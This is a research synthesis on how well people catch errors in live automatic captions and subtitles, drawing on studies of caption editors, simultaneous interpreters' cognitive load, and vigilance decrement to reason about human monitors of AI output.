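The captions ran at 135 words a minute with a word error rate of 9.3%, so they contained about 12.5 errors a minute. Each group of editors removed about 4.2 of these, or 1.4 per editor, leaving about 8.4. Over the whole video, a group removed about 43 of 128 errors.

The same three researchers had already tested live correction in 2023, and Kuhn and colleagues put the reduction in errors at about 30%. They also cite reductions of 30% to 50% when people correct automatic transcripts in general, including those of recorded lectures and webcasts. Editors of recordings usually don't have to keep up with a speaker, so the similar figures suggest that time pressure may not be the only reason people miss errors. But the comparison is loose because the studies used different material and some editors may have stopped early.

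A person working alone achieved less. In *Using Keyword Spotting to Help Humans Correct Captioning Faster*, Gaur, Metze and colleagues (2015) hired 11 online workers, each of whom corrected the captions of one TED talk lasting about 15 minutes. Workers typed only the correct word, and the software searched the recent audio for where it belonged. The word error rate fell from 19.2% to 16.6%, a relative reduction of 14%. The workers supplied 29.5% of the possible corrections, but the software couldn't always use them effectively. In a simulation where every correction was entered within a second, the error rate still fell only to 9.6%.

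When captions are very poor, people may mark only a small part of what is wrong. Wu and Jain (2025), in *EvolveCaptions*, paired 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers with hearing partners who corrected their captions live. The recogniser initially got about half the words wrong. Partners made an average of 72 edits or marks of doubt per session, over the roughly 2,400 words that each speaker read with correction. Judging by the reported error rates, about 1,000 of those words were wrong, or about 14 for every edit or mark. This ratio doesn't show what share of errors partners caught, because one edit could cover a phrase and the corrections were meant to collect words for retraining the recogniser. Partners still described correcting as effortful.

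### How one correction causes the next miss

To correct a live caption, an editor has to notice that a word doesn't match what the speaker said, remember the right word, find the wrong one on the screen, and replace it. The speaker keeps talking during all of this, so the editor then has to find the speaker's current place in the text.

In the German experiment, a new error appeared every 4.8 seconds on average. If a correction takes 8 seconds, 18 more words go by, and one or two of them are wrong. The editor can skip those words or go back to them, but going back means reading old text while listening to new speech. Without the original audio, the editor can still spot a nonsense word but may not notice a missing "not".

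A simple model shows how much this can cost. Suppose an editor misses everything that arrives during a correction but spots every error at other times. If errors arrive at random, *g* seconds apart on average, and each correction takes *s* seconds, then:

share of errors corrected = g / (g + s)

If errors came an average of 4.8 seconds apart and each took 8 seconds to correct, a lone editor would correct 37.5% of them. Halving either the correction time or the speech recogniser's error rate would raise this to about 55%.

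The workers in the TED experiment were close to such a limit. They entered one word every 6.7 seconds, while an error appeared about every 2.2 seconds, so they could correct at most a third of the errors. Most told Gaur and colleagues that it was hard to read, listen and type at the same time, and they mentioned trouble catching up after each correction. In the German study, 15 editors also reported trouble following the video after a correction.

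But the German groups had three editors. If they divided the text evenly, each would face an error only every 14 seconds or so, and the model predicts that they would correct 64% of the errors. They corrected 33%. Typing time alone could explain that result only if each correction took almost half a minute. The editors probably wasted some effort, since 16 participants mentioned editing conflicts. Some of the remaining "errors" may also have been harmless spelling differences that the researchers didn't filter out. Even so, the editors probably failed to notice many errors that they had time to correct.

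### What a one-third reduction leaves out

The reduction is the number of errors removed minus the number added. A group that corrected 50 words and spoiled 7 would get the same result as one that corrected 43 and spoiled none. Workers may have spoiled some words. In the TED experiment, 21.4% of the words a typical worker entered were already correct in the captions, and another 3.9% were misspelled.

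In the TED figures, workers made nine entries a minute, 21.4% of them unnecessary. That is about two false alarms for every 114 correct words, a rate of 1.7%. Combined with the hit rate of 29.5%, this gives a rough estimate of about 1.6 for sensitivity (d′) and about 1.3 for criterion (c). By these estimates, workers could tell wrong words from right ones moderately well. A criterion this high usually means that people are very reluctant to flag errors, but in live correction it may reflect lack of time as much as caution, because workers may see an error while still typing the previous correction. Encouraging workers to flag more errors would not help if they lack the time.

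The German result likewise combines errors that nobody noticed with errors that someone noticed too late to correct. A faster way to make corrections would help only with the second kind. An experiment could separate the two by letting editors mark a doubtful word with a single click. Wu and Jain's system has such a mark, but their total counts marks and edits together.

Late corrections also count as much as immediate ones. Kuhn and colleagues scored the text after the groups had corrected it and describe no cut-off for late changes, so someone reading the captions live would have seen some errors that the final 6.2% does not include.

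The figure also doesn't measure how many serious errors people caught. If 5% of the 128 wrong words were serious, as in earlier studies of live captions, there would have been about six serious errors, and a group that removed 43 errors could have caught all or none of them.

The researchers conclude that correction can bring captions into the range that deaf readers rate as understandable, but their evidence is indirect. They showed 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people parts of the same video, with captions at WERs of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%. The 2% and 5% versions scored clearly higher than the other two. These viewers never saw the corrected captions, whose WER of 6.2% falls between the 5% and 10% versions.

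### Do editors correct the important errors first?

A one-third reduction in errors could matter much more than it sounds if editors concentrate on errors that damage meaning. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that they do, noting that punctuation errors fell by 23% and capitalisation errors by 15%, although the editors were told to ignore both. They also cite earlier studies in which people prioritised correcting errors that affected comprehension.

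The punctuation result is weak support. It shows that editors went beyond their instructions, but a missing comma usually matters less than a wrong word. Editors may also have made some of these corrections incidentally, such as adding a full stop while retyping the end of a sentence. A proper test would grade the severity of every error before and after editing, and compare how many serious and minor errors disappeared.

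Wald and Bain (2007) made an older argument for the same strategy in *Enhancing the Usability of Real-Time Speech Recognition Captioning through Personalised Displays*. If a speaker said 150 words a minute and the recogniser got 22% of them wrong, an editor would face 33 errors a minute. Untrained people using their prototype made at most 11 corrections a minute, and the researchers predicted just over 15 for trained touch typists. But an analysis of one transcript suggested that fewer than 20% of the errors were critical to understanding it, so correcting about seven a minute might be enough.

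By the same reasoning, the German groups would have faced about 2.5 critical errors a minute and removed 4.2 errors of all kinds a minute. At that rate, they could have corrected every critical error if they had been able to identify them. But editors can easily prioritise an important error only once they have seen it, and serious errors look correct.

### What a professional team caught

A study of professional subtitlers shows how much more often people catch obvious errors than plausible ones. Robert and Remael (2017), in *Assessing quality in live interlingual subtitling*, followed a team at the Flemish broadcaster VTM over four episodes of a dance show. The team subtitled the show's one English speaker, a judge, in Dutch. Its four members had different jobs:

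- An interpreter translated the judge's words and spoke the Dutch into speech-recognition software.
- A corrector repaired the text.
- A second interpreter, sharing the corrector's computer, listened to the English, took notes and asked for changes.
- A fourth person released the subtitles.

VTM broadcast the programme with a one-minute delay. The researchers used recordings and a keystroke log to trace who introduced each error and who removed it.

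They counted recognition errors separately from edition errors, which here included mistranslations and mostly came from the first interpreter. The percentages are averages across the episodes, and each correction rate refers to the errors left by the previous person:

| | Recognition errors | Edition errors |
|---|---|---|
| First interpreter corrected | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Corrector corrected | 91.7% | 31.6% |
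| Person releasing subtitles corrected | 38.9% | 7.4% |
| Reached viewers | 3.0% | 61.4% |

Most of the recognition errors produced text that a Dutch reader could see was wrong. But an omission leaves a correct Dutch sentence, so the corrector, who didn't hear the English, couldn't tell that anything was missing. The second interpreter was there to tell the corrector about omissions but rarely caught them. Robert and Remael do not establish why, though writing notes and explaining one change would have left less attention for the next sentence.

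Most of the edition errors that reached viewers were minor, but 39 were missing clauses, and nine gave viewers a wrong meaning that the picture did not correct. The four episodes contained about 2,900 words of subtitles, so viewers received a wrong meaning about once every 320 words.

Interpreters made most of these edition errors, so this evidence comes from a task similar to monitoring AI. The pattern should still concern anyone who monitors machine translation by reading only the output, because they are in the same position as the corrector.

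The corrector and second interpreter together raised subtitle accuracy by about 3 percentage points on a scale adapted from NER, far more than anyone else in the chain. Even so, only two of the four episodes reached 98%. Correction occasionally made subtitles worse. In one case, changes at the corrector's stage doubled the error score, and the person releasing the subtitle had to fix it.

### What a delay buys

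In the German experiment, delaying the audio by 10 and 20 seconds for two of the three editors in a group did not measurably reduce errors. Those groups ended with a WER of 6.5%, against 6.2% for groups whose editors all heard the audio at the same time. But with only five groups in each arrangement, the study could have missed a useful effect. The standard deviation between groups was 0.7 points, so the difference between the two averages is uncertain by about a point in either direction, which is large given that editing lowered the WER by only 3.1 points in total.

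The arrangement placed the second and third editors behind the first to catch errors the first had missed, which is slightly different from using a delay buffer. Wald and Bain had proposed a similar chain, in which a second editor corrects errors the first had no time to fix.

In the TED experiment by Gaur and colleagues, 93% of the valid corrections came within a 10-second window. A 10-second buffer would therefore have let most of the workers' corrections reach the audience in time, but it would not have helped with the 70% of possible corrections that the workers never made.

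With VTM's much longer delay of one minute, almost no recognition errors got through, but most edition errors did. Extra time helps people who already know something is wrong. To find the other errors, the team needed someone to compare the Dutch with the English more thoroughly.

VTM could delay the whole programme, but a lecture or meeting can't be delayed for the people sitting in it. The deaf people whom Kuhn and colleagues consulted strongly preferred as little delay as possible, since many combine captions with lip-reading or some hearing. Moores (2020), in *Fostering access for all through respeaking at live events*, reports that Ofcom's guidelines allow British live subtitles a delay of 3 seconds, but those it sampled in 2015 averaged 5.6 seconds. The average was 7 to 8 seconds when no text was prepared in advance, and another 10 seconds for correction would more than double that.

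### Putting people before the machine

An organisation can also use people to give the software better input, instead of having them repair its output. A small experiment by Alice Pagano, described in *Testing quality of different live subtitling methods* (2025), compared five ways of subtitling Spanish speeches in Italian. The accuracy scores use NTR:

| Method | Accuracy | Average delay | Critical errors |
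|---|---|---|---|
| Student respeaks directly into Italian | 97.1% | 7.0 s | 8 |
| One student interprets, another respeaks the Italian | 98.6% | 11.3 s | 3 |
| Student interprets, software transcribes | 97.2% | 5.7 s | 4 |
| Student respeaks in Spanish, software translates | 97.2% | 6.8 s | At least 3 |
| Software transcribes and translates | 95.4% | 3.0 s | At least 13 |

The fully automatic method was the fastest and least accurate. It turned "the COVID pandemic" into "the bishop pandemic" in a speech by Pope Francis, where a mention of bishops was plausible. The only method to exceed 98% accuracy used two people and took almost four times as long. The trade-off between speed and accuracy depends on these two methods, since the other three had nearly the same accuracy despite different delays.

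Having a student repeat the Spanish speech clearly, with punctuation, cut recognition errors from 61 to one. But the output also had 25 translation errors that did not come from the translation software. The student was not a native Spanish speaker. People who repeat speech for the software prevent many of its errors but add some of their own, as correctors do.

These results come from about eight minutes of speech and four students, who each made one attempt. The delays for the last three methods are estimates because the researcher did not run them fully live. The researcher used Dragon and Google Translate, so the gap between people and machines may have changed considerably since.

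None of the five methods had a person correct automatic subtitles, and Romero-Fresco and Fresno's much larger comparison of automatic and human captions didn't either. Both studies help an organisation choose between people and software, but they don't measure how much a live monitor would improve the software's captions.

### How far students resemble professionals

A trained captioner would very likely correct more than 1.4 errors a minute. The German editors were beginners who used an unfamiliar program for ten minutes, without talking to their teammates, and received a small gift. Moores says respeakers initially train for two to three months, and they learn to adjust subtitles while listening to the speaker and dictating the next ones. VTM's subtitlers all had master's degrees in translation or interpreting, and the corrector and second interpreter could discuss problems as they arose.

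It is unclear how many more errors are caught. British live subtitles averaged 98.55% on NER in Ofcom's last round of tests in 2015, but that score measures the finished subtitles, not how many errors the respeakers caught. VTM's rates do measure this, but only for a team of four working on one speaker's comments. Experience didn't guarantee accuracy at VTM either. The interpreter on the least accurate episode had nine years' experience, although that episode may also have had more overlapping speech.

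In other respects, the students had an easier job than most professionals. They listened to good audio of one clear speaker reading a grammatical script in the students' own language. The captions contained enough errors to keep them busy, and the task lasted ten minutes. A professional may have to work for far longer and deal with unfamiliar names, a poor microphone and several people interrupting each other.

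## Why is it hard to listen, check and correct at the same time?

People who correct live captions struggle to listen, read and type at once, and simultaneous interpreters face a similar problem. They translate a speech aloud while still listening to it, at a pace the speaker sets. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how interpreters cope. Much of the debate concerns two explanations of why interpreting breaks down, one from Daniel Gile, a conference interpreter and researcher in France, and the other from Kilian Seeber of the University of Geneva.

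### One capacity for several tasks

Gile developed his Effort Models in the early 1980s to explain mistakes that he couldn't easily put down to poor language skills, missing background knowledge or a badly delivered speech. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models’ tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, divides the work into three "Efforts". *Listening* means hearing the speech and working out what it means. *Production* means planning the translation and speaking it. *Memory* means holding on to what the speaker has said until it has gone into the translation or faded. Each effort takes attention, and so does *coordination*, the work of dividing attention among the other three:

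total demand = listening + memory + production + coordination

The plus signs are approximate, because two efforts may share some of their work. The model assumes only that doing more of these things at once usually takes more capacity. Interpreting fails when the efforts together need more capacity than the interpreter has. It also fails when the interpreter gives one effort too little attention, even though they had enough capacity in total.

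When an interpreter divides attention unevenly, a difficult phrase can cause an error in an easy sentence that follows it. Suppose a speaker mentions the "Pacific Islands Development Commission", a name from one of Gile's earlier tests. To say it in French, the interpreter has to remember all four words and reverse their order. Meanwhile, the speaker goes on to a short, easy sentence containing the word "not". The interpreter gets the name right but only half hears the next sentence, and a few seconds later translates it without the "not". Gile calls this a *failure sequence*.

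Failure sequences are hard to prove. Gile describes a 1996 study by Martin Granacher, who marked difficult spots in a speech and checked how students interpreted those spots and the passages after them. He found errors in most cases, but the students' own accounts did not clearly support his explanation, and Gile considered the design too loose for firm conclusions.

### Do interpreters work near their limit?

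Gile's *tightrope hypothesis* is that interpreters work close to the limit of their capacity most of the time, so a slight misjudgement or a small extra demand, such as a single long name, is enough to cause an error.

To test whether interpreters' errors come from a shortage of capacity or from difficult passages, Gile asked ten professionals, nine of whom had at least 15 years' experience, to interpret 100 seconds of a press conference from English into French. In the recording, Kodak's new chief executive answered a general question, using one technical term whose translation Gile had given the interpreters beforehand. If difficult passages caused the errors, most of the interpreters should have stumbled in the same places, whereas errors caused by a shortage of capacity should have been more scattered.

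Gile counted only flagrant errors and omissions, and had at least two other interpreters confirm them. These occurred at 17 places in the speech. At eight of these places, only one or two interpreters went wrong, and there was no place where all ten did. The interpreters repeated the task straight away. Of the nine with a usable second recording, six made errors in passages they had interpreted correctly minutes earlier.

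These results make it hard to blame every error on the speech, but limited capacity isn't the only other explanation. Three of the 11 new errors in the second round were omissions of "let's concentrate on that", which an interpreter might well drop on purpose. Difficulty also mattered, since eight of the ten missed the phrase "that will be killers". In *The Effort Models*, a chapter of his textbook for interpreters and translators, Gile (2026) calls the models a didactic construct, a more modest claim than calling them a tested theory of the mind.

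### When tasks need the same resources

Seeber's account starts from the tasks rather than from a single store of capacity. It builds on the work of the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who proposed that people have several kinds of mental resources. As Seeber and Amos (2023), in *Capacity, load, and effort in translation, interpreting and bilingualism*, explain, tasks can differ in three ways:

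- the stage of processing: perceiving, thinking or responding
- the code: verbal and vocal, or spatial and manual
- the sense involved: hearing or sight

Two tasks interfere more when they overlap on these dimensions. A driver can follow a spoken news report more easily than a printed one, because driving already occupies the eyes. Interpreting is difficult because the interpreter hears and produces speech at the same time.

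The two accounts are partly compatible. Gieshoff and Hunziker Heeb (2023), in *Cognitive load and cognitive effort*, observe that models like Seeber's emphasise the demands of the task, while models like Gile's emphasise how people allocate their resources. The two accounts conflict more directly over how close interpreters usually are to their limit.

Seeber and Kerzel (2012), in *Cognitive load in simultaneous interpreting*, looked for that limit by using an eye tracker to measure the pupils of ten professionals as they interpreted from German into English. Pupils widen with mental effort. Some of the German sentences had the verb early, as in English, while others had it at the end, as in "the delegates their decision after a long debate make". An interpreter who waits for that verb can stop speaking briefly, but has to remember the rest of the sentence and then say it while the next one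 begins.

Pupils were wider for the verb-final sentences, but the difference was statistically reliable only in the two seconds after the sentence ended, when they averaged 4.05 mm compared with 4.00 mm. This fits Gile's idea that one sentence can add to the load of the next. But Seeber and Kerzel argue that the result counts against the tightrope hypothesis, because the load rose clearly only during about a quarter of the period they measured. They also did not see the sudden narrowing of the pupil that some earlier researchers had found under overload.

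Their experiment may have missed the moments when overload was most likely. The recordings ran at a comfortable 120 words a minute, the test sentences used common words, and the researchers excluded every test sentence that an interpreter had skipped after falling too far behind. The result is good evidence that professional interpreters have spare capacity in moderate conditions, but weak evidence about what happens when they fail. Van Paridon, Roelofs and Meyer (2019) argue more broadly that existing models do not explain why interpreting breaks down when people speak fast.

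### The cost of falling behind

Interpreters usually start speaking two to three seconds after the speaker. Lee (2002), in *Ear Voice Span in English into Korean Simultaneous Interpretation*, measured this lag in 407 sentences that eight professionals had interpreted, mainly for live television, and found an average of 3 seconds. The English sentences lasted 4.5 seconds on average, so the interpreters typically began a sentence after the speaker had finished about two-thirds of it.

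Lee then compared sentences with short and long lags:

| | Lag under 2 seconds | Lag over 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the sentence | 82.6% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy of the next sentence | 60.0% | 38.6% |
| Lag on the next sentence | 2.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Average length of the English sentence | 16.5 syllables | 24.1 syllables |

The second row looks like a failure sequence. An interpreter who had fallen behind on one sentence was still lagging more than usual at the start of the next, and did much worse on it.

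However, Lee observed these differences in existing recordings and did not control the lag. Sentences with a long lag were also longer, so their difficulty might have caused both the delay and the errors. The accuracy score was based on matching words, which may penalise interpreters who condense to catch up. Lee also doesn't explain why both next-sentence scores are below both scores in the first row, so the gap between the next-sentence scores is more informative than their level.

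A very short lag also has risks, because an interpreter who follows the speaker too closely tends to translate word for word before the meaning is clear. Lee cites earlier research in which experts preferred a longer lag because it gave them a fuller view of the message, but also research in which interpreters left out less when they stayed close. In Lee's recordings, interpreters shortened their lag when the speaker talked faster, apparently to avoid having to remember too much. A caption monitor has less control over how much to remember than these interpreters did, because the software determines how long after the speech each caption appears.

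### Names and numbers

Long names, such as that of the Pacific commission, are difficult because they take a lot of attention to remember and rearrange. A listener can miss a short name, such as "Cliff", in a brief lapse of attention, and can rarely work it out from the rest of the sentence. Gile found high failure rates for both kinds in 1984. His 2026 chapter also lists numbers with several different digits as a common trigger of problems.

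Interpreters do not always struggle with numbers. In the Kodak test, only two of the ten interpreters left out "ninety percent" and "ten percent", while seven left out "highest resolution". But wrong numbers are especially hard for a caption monitor to catch, since they rarely look wrong.

Writing while listening makes names harder to catch. In another of his experiments, Gile had students interpret consecutively, listening to a passage first and translating it afterwards. Those who took notes got more names wrong than those who only listened. Writing takes longer than speaking, and the students also had to decide what to write. A monitor who types a correction while the speaker continues also has to decide what to write, and write it, while listening.

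### Reading the speech while hearing it

Interpreters sometimes have the text of a speech in front of them, either a manuscript or captions made by a person or a machine. Their job is then similar to a caption monitor's, because they hear one version while reading another and have to cope when the two differ.

In *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text*, Chmiel, Janikowski and Lijewska studied twenty-four professional conference interpreters who heard a speech and saw its text. The researchers deliberately made some numbers, names and ordinary words in the text differ from what the speaker said. The interpreters tended to follow the text, although professional practice is to follow the speaker. A wrong word in the text made them less accurate, but the researchers found no evidence that a matching word helped.

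Chmiel and colleagues offer two explanations. Sight may override hearing when the two conflict, which psychologists call the Colavita effect. Or the interpreters may have relied on the text as the safer choice. Their task was to interpret the speech, not to report discrepancies, so a monitor who expects errors might be less influenced by the text. Even so, the result is worrying for live monitoring, because the caption being checked may replace the monitor's memory of what the speaker said.

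Timing probably matters as well. *Modeling multimodal processing in Simultaneous Interpreting* (Seeber, 2016) predicts that text helps an interpreter only when it is synchronized with the speech, and adds load when it is not. People can merge sight and sound if the sound comes no more than 40 milliseconds before the image or 240 milliseconds after it. These limits appear to come from research on watching someone speak, and those for text may differ. But live captions often trail the speech by several seconds, far outside that range.

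Newer studies have measured how interpreters coordinate listening and reading. Yang, Li and Lei (2025), in *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text*, tracked the eyes of 15 professionals and 30 trainees as they interpreted between Chinese and English at three speeds. When the speech was faster, participants took less time to go from hearing to reading, from reading to speaking, and from hearing to speaking. This agrees with what Lee found without text. Zhu (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of Presentation Mode on Cognitive Load*, had 19 professionals and 17 students interpret from a screen with four different arrangements of speaker and slides, and found that the arrangement made a difference. Screen layout might therefore also matter for people checking AI output.

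Researchers still disagree about whether text helps interpreters overall. In 2023 Seeber and Amos called the few available data on slides, manuscripts and captions inconclusive, and *Simultaneous interpreting (with text)* (2025), an experiment with young professionals, starts from the same disagreement. A live AI transcript may be harder to use than a manuscript because it arrives after the speech and nobody has checked it.

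### From interpreter to caption monitor

Monitoring is in some ways easier than interpreting, because a monitor checks output that someone else produces. A monitor has nothing to say or type while the captions are right, and reading is quick. Seeber and Amos give typical rates of 240 to 260 words a minute for silent reading and 150 to 160 for comfortable listening, so reading the captions of an ordinary speech should take about 60% as long as listening to it.

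Monitoring captions is harder than interpreting in other ways. An interpreter under pressure can leave out a detail or choose a vaguer word, but a monitor can't control when the software makes mistakes. The monitor also has to compare two versions of the speech, while the interpreter works from one. Listeners can notice when an overloaded interpreter falls silent or skips a sentence, but an overloaded monitor lets captions through just as if they were correct.

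Gile and Seeber designed their models for interpreting, so applying them to monitors is an inference. Suppose that captions run four seconds behind the speech. The speaker says "fifteen per cent", and the caption reads "fifty per cent". The monitor has to do the following:

1. Hear "fifteen" and understand it.
2. Remember it for four seconds while the speaker says about ten more words.
3. Read "fifty" in the caption, where it makes sense.
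4. Compare it with the remembered number, which the caption may already have displaced.
5. Find the word on the screen and type the right one, which might take eight seconds.

In Gile's terms, the monitor does the first four steps continuously and already has to coordinate them. Typing adds another demand. If the monitor has little capacity to spare, typing takes attention away from listening, memory or reading, and the monitor misses the next error.

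In Seeber's terms, the steps interfere with each other to different degrees. Hearing and reading use different senses, but both require verbal thinking, as do comparing the words and composing the correction. Typing occupies the hands, so it should disturb listening less than speaking the correction aloud. But finding the word and watching the cursor compete with reading the new captions. Clicking on a doubtful word to mark it should interfere least, because the monitor only has to point, not compose new wording.

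Both accounts suggest that making a correction can cause a monitor to miss errors even after they finish typing. Suppose the monitor types from second 4 to second 12, and the speaker says "not" at second 10. The caption appears at second 14 without the "not". The monitor can read the caption by then, but they never took in the spoken word, so they have nothing to compare it with.

The earlier estimate that a lone editor would correct 37.5% of errors left this out. If the monitor takes in no speech while typing, and can detect errors only by comparing them with the speech, the 4-second caption delay adds to the 8 seconds that each correction takes. With errors still 4.8 seconds apart, the share corrected falls to:

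4.8 / (4.8 + 8 + 4) ≈ 29%

This figure is pessimistic, because people do hear something while they type. As a simple remedy, the operator could delay the sound in the monitor's headphones by the same four seconds. The monitor would then hear each word as its caption appeared and have much less to remember, and the audience would not have to wait any longer. This would work only if the caption delay were fairly steady, and the monitor could still miss captions while typing.

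An experiment with planted errors could test this. Some monitors would get a plausible error a few seconds after a dense list of names, or after another error that needed correcting. Others would get the same error after an easy, correct passage. If failure sequences occur in monitoring, the first group should miss the planted error more often, and the difference should shrink as more time passes between the difficult material and the error. The researchers could repeat the test with the sound in step with the captions, and with monitors who click, type or speak to report errors. If Seeber is right, speaking should cause the most misses even when all three methods take equally long. The researchers would also need to count false alarms to calculate sensitivity as well as the hit rate.

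### Why interpreters work in pairs

Courts and conferences usually employ two interpreters who take turns. In a position paper on court interpreting, the American professional association NAJIT (2016) describes partners who switch every 20 to 30 minutes, at their discretion and depending on how demanding the work is. It traces the practice to the Nuremberg and Tokyo war crimes trials.

The custom is therefore about half a century older than a 1998 pilot study in which Barbara Moser-Mercer, Alexander Künzli and Marina Korac examined how longer turns affected the quality of interpreting and the interpreters' physical and psychological stress. They concluded that interpreters who work for more than about 30 minutes risk a decline in quality, apparently for both physical and psychological reasons.

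Interpreters may not notice the decline. NAJIT's *Interpreter’s Fatigue*, apparently referring to the same study, reports that interpreters' judgement of their own output became unreliable as they worked longer. NAJIT's *When Perception is not a Reality* adds that an interpreter may continue for another half-hour before realising anything is wrong, but doesn't name the studies behind this.

This is reasonable evidence for taking turns but weak evidence for 30-minute turns, because a pilot study can't show that 30 minutes is better than 20 or 40. The right length probably depends on conditions. *Remote interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, 2003) found in a controlled experiment that the quality of interpreters' work declined faster when they worked remotely. Attention can also fade much sooner than half an hour. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and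 Almor, 2025) found that it faded in sessions of about 12 minutes in which people watched for targets while doing a simulated driving task.

For caption monitors, the finding about self-judgement may be more useful than the half-hour figure. If tired monitors overestimate how well they are doing, an organisation should rotate them on a schedule rather than wait for them to ask. It would have to find the right interval by testing its own monitors, for instance by comparing how many planted errors they catch early and late in a shift.

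Handing over to another monitor also takes attention. *The impact of remote interpreting settings on interpreter experience and performance* (Chmiel et al., 2025) describes trials in which EU interpreters worked from home and found it stressful to manage chat channels, microphone settings and handovers. Two remote monitors would have similar trouble if they changed over in the middle of a difficult passage. Overlapping for a minute or two would let the incoming monitor get used to the speaker's voice and learn the names in use while the other was still correcting.

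## Does a monitor miss more as the watch goes on?

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter about tank crews, notes that the operators were motivated and well trained but missed more signals the longer they watched.

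In 1948, Mackworth published results from the clock test, a laboratory version of the job. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how people watched a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps over a plain white background for two hours, and had to report its occasional double jumps. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call such a fall the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments, according to the National Research Council chapter, the fall was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

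Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but that urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

### Less able, less willing or not watching

People might miss more signals as a watch goes on because they get worse at telling signals from everything else (lower *sensitivity*), become less willing to report a doubtful signal (a higher *criterion*), or stop watching for short periods (*lapses*).

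Two experiments published in 1963 led to opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal but no worse at detecting it. J. F. Mackworth (not Norman Mackworth) and M. M. Taylor asked people to spot a brief pause in a steadily moving clock hand, and found that sensitivity fell. It fell even when people had to choose an answer every time, so reluctance to report could not explain the drop. Klein and Feltmate point out that, oddly, detections didn't decline in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 study. But Broadbent and Gregory also found no loss of sensitivity in a second experiment in 1965.

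Part of the explanation may be the *event rate*, the number of items a person has to check per minute, whether or not anything is wrong. In 1965 J. F. Mackworth had people watch a series of flashes for brighter ones, and found that their sensitivity fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Raja Parasuraman refined this in 1979 by playing people 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they had to compare with their memory of the usual one. Hits and false alarms fell in all the groups, a sign that people were growing more cautious, but sensitivity fell only in the group that made memory comparisons at the fast rate.

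A caption monitor also relies on memory, because the speaker's words have usually gone by the time the caption appears. Whether the event rate is high depends on what counts as an event. A caption every 5 seconds is 12 events a minute, fewer than in either of Parasuraman's conditions. But if the monitor has to check each word, 135 words a minute is more than four times Parasuraman's fast rate. Captions and agents' actions also often arrive at unpredictable times, which could make monitors miss more. The National Research Council chapter reports that people detect fewer signals when events arrive unpredictably, because they can't rest between them.

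In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority, including many with slow events or no memory comparison. This seemed to be strong evidence that monitors miss more because they become less able to detect signals. However, only eight of the conditions used memory comparisons with symbols such as letters or digits, which would be the closest match to captions.

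### How caution can look like lost ability

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of the evidence for lost sensitivity was an artefact. Most vigilance tasks are so easy or so short that people make almost no false alarms. If people become more cautious about reporting a signal, the only visible change is then a drop in hits, which looks like lost ability, as Skinner and Giesbrecht also warn.

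Suppose a monitor checks 500 correct captions in each half-hour, along with some wrong ones. At first, the monitor catches 80% of the errors and would flag only one correct caption in 1,000, so the most likely count of false alarms is zero. The monitor then becomes more cautious, but no less able, and catches 60%. The true false-alarm rate drops to about one in 8,500, but the count is still zero. Since z has no finite value for a rate of zero, researchers substitute a small number, here half a false alarm in 500 captions, or 0.1%:

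| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 80% | 0.1% | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Second half-hour, true values | 60% | 0.01% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Second half-hour, as calculated | 60% | 0.1% (substituted) | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The calculation reports a clear loss of sensitivity that never happened, and only half of the change in criterion.

Thomson and his co-authors tested their argument in an online experiment. People had to respond whenever a word in a stream named a four-legged animal. For one group, some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs, such as "canary" or "lobster". The lures produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, they found that people had become more cautious over time but no worse at telling the two apart.

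Nicholas Fraulini and four colleagues objected that lures change the task, because people then have to separate animals from objects and four-legged animals from others. Each distinction may have its own sensitivity and criterion. Klein and Feltmate add that Thomson's paper leaves out large parts of the earlier research. For instance, the artefact can't easily explain J. F. Mackworth and Taylor's result, because most of their conditions produced many false alarms.

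The same five critics, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), then repeated the word experiment in a laboratory. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, 130 students watched words that appeared every 1.3 seconds for about 12 minutes. Hits and false alarms both fell, the criterion rose, and sensitivity increased slightly. Like Thomson, the critics found no evidence of lost sensitivity on this task, though they still warn against applying his method to vigilance research in general.

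### Finding the lapses

Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested in 1963 that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. A person who isn't watching makes neither hits nor false alarms, so these lapses lower both rates. That pattern looks like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity, so researchers need a different kind of test to detect the lapses.

In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani devised a test that varies the strength of the signal to show why a monitor misses more over time. The same idea would work with captions. A tester could insert errors that range from barely noticeable to glaring and plot the share that the monitor flags at each level, which should give an S-shaped curve. If the monitor becomes more cautious, the whole curve shifts, so an error has to be more obvious before the monitor flags it. If the monitor gets worse at telling errors from correct captions,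 the curve gets flatter. If the monitor's attention lapses, the top of the curve drops, because the monitor misses even glaring errors.

McCarley and Yamani compared curves from the beginning and end of a watch and found all three changes. Later studies have supported the increases in lapses and caution more strongly than the loss of sensitivity. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for more caution, and only weak evidence for lost sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in a preregistered replication titled *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decline to caution and lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, reports no change in sensitivity.

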